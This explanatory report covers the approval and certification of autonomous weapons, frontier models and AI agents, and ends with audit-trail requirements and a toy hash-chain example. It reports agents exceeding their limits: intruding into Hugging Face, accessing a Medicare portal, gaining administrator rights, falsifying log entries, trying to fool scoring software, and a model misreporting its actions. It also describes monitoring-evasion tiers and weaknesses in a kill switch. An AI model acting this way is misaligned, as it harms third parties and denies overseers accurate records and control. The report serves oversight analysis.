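The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", has no fixed meaning. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the government says the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It does not require manual control of the weapon, because people can exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use it. An officer who sends the drone over one valley for an hour might therefore satisfy the requirement without seeing the launchers it destroys. Human control then depends mostly on the limits set beforehand, much as it does for an AI agent with an operating envelope.

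The directive also gives no figure for how often a weapon may fail. Reviewers look for a design that minimises failures, but the glossary defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The FAA's numerical limits at least give different reviewers the same standard. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

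The written requirements for stopping a weapon are stronger. A weapon that can't complete an attack within its limits must break it off or get more input from an operator. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. But according to the Congressional Research Service, one of the main arguments for autonomous weapons is that they could work where communications are poor. If an enemy is jamming the radio link, the operator can't send the order to stop, and the weapon has to detect for itself that something is wrong, which the Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian failed to do.

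### What escapes the review

Apart from semi-autonomous weapons, three kinds of system are exempt from senior review. Two are operator-supervised defences that attack equipment, not people. The first protects bases and crewed vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and the second protects uncrewed vehicles. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles would typically qualify. The third kind uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for example by jamming a drone's electronics. These exemptions are fairly easy to defend, since a person who had to approve each shot at a missile would often be too late.

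The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to assess because it assumes that the operator actually selects the targets. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces used an Anthropic chatbot to identify almost a thousand targets, according to a Washington Post report relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. That is about one target every minute and a half over 24 hours. If operators approved such a list by reflex, the weapons they fired would still count as semi-autonomous. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme for banks, reflexive approval would move an agent up a tier.

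*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. That would close much of the gap. It would also bring a lot of ordinary military software into the review, so the officials would need more staff or a narrower definition.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles or mines, among other things. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed cyber systems and that the department saw no need to include them in this one. Those policies may well be adequate, but an agent that breaks into computer networks is the military system most like the AI agents discussed so far, and it could run a whole mission without these three officials ever having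 reviewed it.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. Testing and legal review are still required. The provision sets no time limit and doesn't define "urgent". Since the defence act for fiscal 2026, the department has had to notify Congress of any waiver, so routine use of the provision is less likely to go unnoticed outside the department.

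### A rewrite that is overdue

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline passed in early September. No new version had appeared by the end of that month, according to RTVI, and none seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text still appears to be in force.

There are some hints about where the rewrite might go. In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine, which now envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats removed from a draft UN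 text on autonomous weapons a requirement for people to check AI-selected targets, RTVI reported.

The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to write the review into law. Its bill would require weapons to have a means for people to intervene and to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository of reports on failures and near misses. The directive requires only that the technology be auditable by "relevant personnel", so the bill would come much closer to a real audit trail. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Congress had passed neither by November 17, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

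### A record outsiders can't see

Very little public evidence shows how the review works in practice. In 2019, seven years after the review began, the Congressional Research Service found that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When civil society groups asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). As of March 2026, senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed lethal autonomous weapons.

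An empty record could mean that few weapons have needed the review, or that the services design and label their weapons to avoid it. Lawfare reports that some leaders in the department had seen the 2012 version as a bureaucratic barrier to building autonomous systems, which would have given programme managers a good reason to keep their weapons semi-autonomous.

The 2023 rewrite was partly an attempt to fix this. It added a flowchart and the working group. Breaking Defense found that supporters welcomed it because it made a vague process usable without imposing major new limits. Horowitz called it "not a major policy change" and stressed that it prohibits no particular weapon. Klare (2023) wrote in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment* that it seemed designed to get autonomous weapons into service. These accounts are compatible, because a clear procedure helps weapons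 get approved and also leaves less room to claim that nobody knew approval was necessary.

Human Rights Watch argues that the department needs to be more open if people are to trust the policy, and wants it to be clear who decides whether a weapon needs review. The department has a reason for some secrecy, since an enemy who knew how a weapon chose its targets could design decoys for it, but that reason doesn't apply to a yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but that report goes to the defence committees.

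Reviewers have to confirm that a weapon's AI is consistent with the department's plan for responsible AI, but parts of that plan are unfinished. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, found that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were incomplete in April 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts. The watchdog also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, and three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Those projects included tools as well as weapons, and some were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show that reviewers have approved an unmonitored weapon.

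### Several signatures, one department

All the approvers work for the organisation that wants the weapon, under the same defence secretary. They have different expertise, and a policy official may well object to something an engineer would accept, but they rely largely on tests and documents from within the department. By contrast, a medical company testing a risky device needs the consent of the FDA and a review board, neither of which it runs.

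The secretary, Pete Hegseth, wants autonomous weapons quickly. He is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to begin operating by October 1, 2027, and the two officials leading the work report directly to him (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo he signed in September on counter-drone weapons tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and requires a signed explanation for every rejected request (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). It doesn't change Directive 3000.09, but an official deciding whether to hold up an autonomous weapon presumably knows about the memo.

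The department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose testers are separate from the programmes they test, judges whether major weapons have met the standards for realistic trials. This review is probably the best check on a service's own account of its weapon. Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate bill would write the existing review process into law, so a future secretary could not abolish it by rewriting a directive. It would also give the testers more to do, but approval would still come from inside the department.

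## Frontier AI models: government review and company sign-off

The United States has no written rule about who must approve a frontier model, although the Pentagon has one for autonomous weapons. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and many AI agents run on them. But in June 2026 the government made one company withdraw two frontier models and decided which customers could try a third.

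### A voluntary review before release

American officials test frontier models by agreement with the companies. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the standards agency NIST, evaluate their models before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the government since 2024.

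President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a review of AI models' hacking ability. Under the order, the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public launch. The government also helps choose these partners, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences first.

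Companies don't have to take part, and the order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. But *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes how much machinery for review the order sets up. Officials went over the resulting framework with the largest AI companies on August 4. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026), and smaller labs were unhappy about that (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). There is a good reason to keep the tests secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. That reason is much weaker for the procedure, and a small company can't easily prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't seen.

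### Two models withdrawn

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. The government did not publish the directive, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

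Anthropic understood the concern to be a way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Officials had reportedly raised no objection when Anthropic told them about the planned release. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable after about 18 days, and customers regained access a day later.

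OpenAI had a milder version of the same experience. At the government's request, it first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned the company not to go ahead until more agencies signed off. In July, after further government testing, OpenAI got permission for a public launch. It had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions during the review, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approves OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout after safety testing*.

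The government has both blocked and approved frontier models, but outsiders cannot tell which requirement Fable 5 failed or which ones GPT-5.6 had to meet. By contrast, when California banned Waymo from freeways, the state gave its reasons and said what the company had to demonstrate. Anthropic objected to the process. In a statement quoted in WDIV's *Anthropic says has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute with a fair and transparent procedure based on technical facts.

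### California's frontier law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The state can fine companies that break these rules, but it does not approve models.

Each company writes its own framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks such as a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in one incident. It also serves as a public summary of OpenAI's safety measures under a European code of practice. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the level OpenAI itself considers acceptable.

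The law therefore turns a company's promises into duties, which gives the company a reason to promise less. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a group that campaigns for stronger nonprofit control of OpenAI, argues that OpenAI has done so. Under its older Preparedness Framework, OpenAI works with outsiders to test models. In its newer framework, which the state can enforce, it says only that it "may" seek their input. The older framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use, while the newer one mostly covers models released to the public. OpenAI says the newer framework meets the legal baseline and the older one goes further.

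### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for the systems people build with them. The developer of a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. The developer does not need permission to release the model. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, if necessary by having a model restricted or withdrawn.

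Before selling a high-risk system, the provider has to show through a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as those on data quality, accuracy, logging and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. An outside body assesses some biometric systems and AI in certain products that already need outside checks. In ISO/IEC's terms, most of these assessments would end in a declaration, not a certificate.

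The EU has postponed these requirements to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. A substantial modification will require a new assessment, unless the provider described the change in advance and the first assessment covered it. This exception is similar to the change control plans that the FDA approves for medical devices, but in most cases no regulator will have reviewed the provider's plan.

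Whether an agent needs an assessment depends on its use. One that rejects job applicants would be high-risk, while one that runs a company's advertising account for a month without supervision probably would not be, even though it is more autonomous. The Act indirectly restricts the autonomy of high-risk systems, because their overseers must be able to override or reverse the output as well as stop the system. An observer at Level 5 on the Feng scale can only switch the agent off.

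| Measure | Legal force | Main subject | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2, 2026 | Voluntary | A model's hacking ability | None under the order |
| US directive of June 12, 2026 | Binding on one company | Access by foreign nationals | Suspended two models |
| California's frontier law | Binding | The company's own framework, reports and incidents | Fines, but no approval |
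| EU rules for general-purpose models | Binding | Systemic risks and safeguards | No prior approval, but later restriction or withdrawal |
| EU conformity assessment | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | A system in a high-risk use | The provider may not sell the system without it |

None of these measures approves a level of autonomy. A company can use the same model in a chatbot that drafts payments for a person to check and in an agent that makes payments on its own. A review of the model does not determine which use is acceptable. The EU assessment comes closest because it covers a complete system in a particular use, but it has no autonomy scale and its result is only a yes or no.

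### Safety cases at OpenAI

The companies have more detailed procedures than the governments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, the model trains and works in sealed environments with no live internet access. It then goes to OpenAI's employees for practical work, and finally to customers. The model must pass a safety review before each move, and the reviewers look at the safeguards as well as the model.

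The evidence changes from stage to stage. Early on, OpenAI can't be confident that a model will behave as intended, so it relies mainly on containing and monitoring the model. As the model gets more access, OpenAI relies more on the model's behaviour and on controls in the product. This order is sensible and resembles the Pentagon's two reviews. OpenAI adopted much of this approach after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, in July.

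According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), every research job that involves agents must also be linked to an approved safety case. A central service called Control Room gives each job an identification number. The job presents this number each time it needs output from a model, and the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission to continue. If a monitor detects a problem, it can have the job marked as terminated, and the model stops producing output for it within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every request is refused.

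Feng and colleagues left the design of an off-switch open, and this switch is a good answer to part of the problem. It does not depend on the agent's own code, because the block is in the software that runs the model. But the switch can only prevent further output. It can't recall an email or reverse a payment, and a fast agent can do a lot in 35 seconds. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, not the agents that its customers run. For those, the company has other ways to take a model down.

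OpenAI grades something close to autonomy. Its governance framework has three tiers for "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.

| Tier | What the model can do | How well people can watch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete complex tasks, but not as well as an expert | It deceives only in narrow situations, when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Match an expert on long, complex tasks | It can reliably evade detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning |
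| 3 | Outperform the best experts on most complex projects and work alone for long periods | Monitoring can't reliably rule out that it is evading control |

These tiers measure capability, not permission, and OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory. The scale still suggests that the models best able to carry out a whole mission alone may also be the best at hiding how they did it. If so, a certifier who relied on the agent's logs and written reasoning would have the least reliable evidence for the most capable agents.

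OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026 after internal tests. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Either fault would disqualify an agent from the top tier, because people who see only the results of a mission depend on an honest account of it. The decision counts in favour of OpenAI's process, though OpenAI itself set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results.

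### What a board can block

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's executives ordinarily decide whether to approve them. A committee of directors oversees these decisions.

That committee, the Safety and Security Committee, has considerable formal power and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the model was within the company's own risk limits, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The California Attorney General's *Final Executed MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025) requires the company's directors,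 who sit on a separate board, to ignore shareholders' financial interests when they decide questions of safety and security, a requirement that ordinary company directors don't have.

The committee has used its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a court case that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its requests for more information had delayed other models, with no resistance from the company. By that measure, it has done far more than Boeing's board did before the 737 MAX crashes. Not For Private Gain still doubts that the committee can do the job. The committee's members are part-time, it has no publicly known dedicated staff, and in September 2026 Kolter was the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the company's board. OpenAI has also not explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

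A power to block a release is also weaker than a requirement to approve it. If approval is required, a model can't be released until the committee signs off. A committee that can only object has to find out about a problem in time, because the release goes ahead if it does nothing. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the containment failures that came before the Hugging Face intrusion.

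Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports and on external review of them, and it requires approval in one situation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that, under a condition added in version 3.0, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the directors, must both approve when the company goes ahead partly on the basis of a model's "marginal" risk, meaning the danger it adds to what already exists. Extra approval is sensible here because every company could argue that its rivals already sell something as dangerous. That may be true, but the total risk would keep rising if they all acted on it. However, the two bodies are not wholly independent of each other, and neither is a government.

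Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from all of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The committee has to see that problems get fixed, but the accord does not require the committee's approval for a release. It also names no common auditor or test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can satisfy it differently.

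### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In an earlier short trial, between July 21 and August 11, 2026, one researcher each from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. An evaluator who only tested the finished model from outside would have had little chance of finding that weakness.

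The public learned much less than OpenAI did. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood published a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators were not free to reveal those redactions on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

Anthropic's arrangement, announced in October, is more open. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported. Anthropic can't veto their publications. It can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. METR is the only evaluator on these terms.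 Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need its approval before they publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison is fair on access, but METR has less power. It is there by invitation and can only publish, whereas a bank can't ask its examiners to leave and their regulator can order the bank to change.

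OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Transluce will assess how good the company's alignment tests are, and Goodfire will study what happens inside the models. Apollo's list is a good example of breaking a safety case into parts that an outsider can try to disprove.

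OpenAI's limits on publication are tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

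In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as an employee. Critics argue that these agreements fall well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Thezvi's more basic objection is that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A certifier would have to do so. None of the assessors at either company can stop a release.

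### The dispute over licensing

These arrangements leave a model's release to its developer unless the government improvises. People who find that unsatisfactory disagree about what should replace it.

The strictest proposal would require a company to get a licence from a regulator before releasing a powerful model, or perhaps even before training one. Altman recommended a licensing agency to the US Senate in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed one that September. Supporters argue, as in aviation, that some failures are too serious to discover after release, and that only prior approval puts the burden of proof on the company. Opponents answer that a licence favours large companies that can afford the paperwork, slows useful products, and depends on a regulator with enough experts to judge the evidence. Approval can also be slow compared with the pace of AI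 releases. The FAA needed almost a decade for one variant of the 737 MAX, while OpenAI was ready to replace GPT-6 Astra in less than a month.

The June order adopts the opponents' position, but later events weaken their case. Officials still made release decisions without a licensing law, but they had no published criteria, and companies had no deadline to plan around and no clear way to contest the result. A statute could at least provide all three, even if it required approval for very few models.

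OpenAI now asks for mandatory rules but does not call for licences. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's head of global affairs, wants Congress to require common tests, independent assessments and incident reports from the few laboratories building the most capable systems. He concedes that these laboratories largely set their own rules today. Limiting rules to the largest developers would spare small companies the paperwork, but it is a poor substitute for certifying agents because it would leave out a small company that builds an unsafe agent on someone else's model.

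Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. Companies have the expertise and can revise a technical standard much faster than a legislature can amend a law. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body of their own by early 2027, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The risk is that a body funded by three competitors will write standards that all three already meet. Government supervision is a possible remedy. American stockbrokers fund their own regulator, FINRA, but a government agency supervises it and must approve most of its rules.

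Fusco proposes a lighter duty, under which companies would notify a regulator but would not need a licence. The company could proceed, but the regulator would know which systems exist and whom to call when something goes wrong. This would cost little and would help a government that currently relies on voluntary disclosure. It would not prevent a bad release unless the regulator could also act on the notice, for example by ordering a pause while it investigated.

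In November 2023, Senator John Thune, with Amy Klobuchar and others, introduced a bill that would have had the Commerce Department set testing standards for the highest-impact AI systems and let companies certify their own compliance. The bill lapsed at the end of that Congress. Self-certification was attractive because the government would need few inspectors and could still penalise false statements. But it works best when a requirement is precise, such as the maximum voltage of a charger. Whether an AI system is "safe to run a mission alone" is a judgement that a company can make honestly and still get wrong.

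Others think existing law is enough. Companies already face lawsuits, consumer protection law and criminal law, and rules written for this year's models may not fit next year's. Trump takes a similar position on new safety rules. He called the September accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. His June order directs prosecutors to prioritize enforcing existing laws against people who use AI to break into computers. Those laws apply well to a criminal who tells an agent to break in, but much less well when nobody did, as at Hugging Face, because computer crimes generally require intent. Lawsuits can compensate victims, but only after the harm and only if someone can prove what the agent did.

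Part of this disagreement is about whether companies will stop themselves. The cancelled Astra release suggests that they sometimes will. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that they can also fail to stop when they should, since OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests days after agents crashed one of its servers. The second example matters more for the highest tier, where nobody can correct the agent later. It supports some form of prior approval for agents with dangerous access, but it does not show that every new model needs a licence.

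### Standards for agents at NIST

Any of these schemes would need technical standards for agents, and few exist. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents from different companies work together, and research on agents' security and identity.

Identity is the part most relevant to certification. Suppose an employee lets an agent use her account to pay suppliers. The bank's records then show that she made every payment. If the agent has its own credentials, tied to her authority and to a limit of, say, $5,000 per payment, the bank can refuse anything larger and its records show whether she or the agent made each payment. Without something like this, an audit trail can't establish on whose authority an agent acted. NIST has asked for public comments on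 how to secure, identify and authorise agents.

The work is voluntary, and NIST does not certify agents or decide how autonomous they may be. But an industry standard can matter if a regulator accepts it, as the FAA accepts DO-178C. A standard for agents' identity could become a condition of approval in the same way, though some regulator would first need the legal power to approve agents.

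## The Hugging Face intrusion and what a certified audit trail needs

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack, agents running on those models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had approved or certified that mission, but people then had to work out from records what a large number of unsupervised agents had done. A certifier of the highest tier would have to do the same after any serious failure.

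### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself, through monitoring software that uses a language model to pick out serious alerts. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, it had recorded more than 17,000 events but didn't know which model was behind them. Its later, fuller account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days.

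Much of that record came from the agents' own logs. While fighting off the attack, Hugging Face's staff obtained some of these logs from a computer outside both companies that the agents had used as a base, and then matched them with logs from their own systems. The agents had encrypted many of their instructions, and the staff deciphered most of them, but not all, with the help of another AI model. The count of 17,600 therefore covers only the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the true total may be higher.

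Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026). Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, pointed out that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the command. A log that recorded the commands without their settings would have made these simulations look like sabotage.

OpenAI also had evidence of the intrusion but didn't know it at first. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. OpenAI reports that Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and one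 outside account. The two companies discovered from this overlap that they were investigating the same event.

### Seven hundred agents, not one

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had much fuller records for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

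Wijk and colleagues' account differs from Hugging Face's in two ways. Hugging Face's summary describes a single agent, while Wijk and colleagues counted about 700 that took part in the attack. Hugging Face also inferred that the agent wanted to steal the answers to its test, but the transcripts suggested that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face had good records of what happened to it, but they were a poor guide to who had done it and why.

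OpenAI's records were flawed too. The transcripts lacked nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on their main message channel. They showed when each run started and ended but not when each action took place, so the investigators estimated those times and checked their method against 20 exact times. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately falsified some of the entries recording their tool use, apparently as small experiments. By the time OpenAI copied the messages on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over machines that stored the messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered them in any way that matters, but can't rule it out.

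The investigators also depended on the company they were investigating. OpenAI set the dates they could look at, supplied the data and could redact anything that was not already public. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to get through so much text, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI did supply more data when they asked, and they report that, apart from the redactions they mark, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

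### An email to a tip-off inbox

Hugging Face detected its intruder, but Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, learned about a different OpenAI agent only because OpenAI told it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in parliament.

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into an Australian Medicare statistics portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented this by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs. The team emailed the agency's inbox for public tips on September 10. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on September 15. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the incident on September 23, as reported in The Straits Times' *Australia PM Albanese says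 OpenAI agent breached government website in June*.

OpenAI's email said its review had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or kept a way back in. When the email arrived, the agency had only the word of the company whose agent had broken in, though that company may well be right, and the government also believes that no personal data leaked. McMullen, in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*, argues that governments need to hold their own records so that they don't have to rely on a company's word. She runs a company that sells security for agents, but the timeline supports her argument.

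Australia plans to make AI companies report immediately when a model acts out of control, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The announcement set no deadlines or penalties and did not define "out of control". A reporting duty could have eliminated the 29-day delay between OpenAI's internal note and its email, but not the 54 days before the note, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the incident.

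### What the record has to contain

These two cases give a fairly clear idea of what an outsider would have to check before certifying an agent's audit trail.

The record has to be complete, including failed attempts, refused requests, messages to other agents and the exact settings of each command. A certifier can test for completeness by sampling. Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages at random and looked in their transcripts for the action that had produced each one. A certifier could do the same with an agent's payments or emails, starting with those that arrived and checking that the log shows the action behind each one.

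Each entry also has to identify one agent and the person on whose authority it acted. If 700 agents share a login, the log shows only that one of them did something. In *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*, a FedScoop opinion piece, the consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposes that every government AI agent come with an "authority statement" listing its credentials, the networks it can reach and what it may do without approval. An auditor could then compare the log with the statement to find breaches. The log should also record people's decisions. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a proposal from IBM staff, would log whether a human reviewer approved, changed or refused each high-impact action, and which version of the rules was in force.

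Every system that writes to the log needs to take its time from a common source. Suppose a manager withdraws an agent's spending authority at 10:01 and the agent pays a supplier at 10:02. If the clocks on the systems that recorded these two events can differ by two minutes, an auditor couldn't tell from the record whether the payment was authorised. Because agents act quickly, even a difference of a few seconds may matter.

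Someone besides the operator must hold a copy of the record, and neither the operator nor the agent should be able to change it unnoticed. The record should be kept long enough for harm to come to light. Services Australia heard about the June access after 83 days, when a log kept for only 30 days would already have been deleted. A missed diagnosis by a device like IDx-DR may go unnoticed for years, so even a year would be too short.

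Investigators also need a right to see the record. METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of agents' misbehaviour, as The Decoder reported, but it and Redwood got access only because OpenAI invited them. Certification could require the operator to agree beforehand that named investigators can take the logs after a serious incident without asking permission, and that they decide what to publish, with narrow exceptions for things like personal data.

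### Three entries and their fingerprints

The standard way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain. A hash, or fingerprint, is a number that a computer calculates from a piece of data. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry itself and on the previous fingerprint, so changing one entry changes its fingerprint and all the later ones.

A toy version calculates each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 10, adding the amount of the new payment, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The chain starts from zero. Suppose an agent makes three payments, and its operator later wants the second one to look smaller.

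| Entry | Original log | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pays $40 | 40 | Pays $40 | 40 |
| 2 | Pays $900 | 39 | Pays $90 | 5 |
| 3 | Pays $25 | 27 | Pays $25 | 75 |

For the original second entry, 40 × 10 + 900 = 1,300, which has a remainder of 39 when divided by 97. For the third, 39 × 10 + 25 = 415, which has a remainder of 27.

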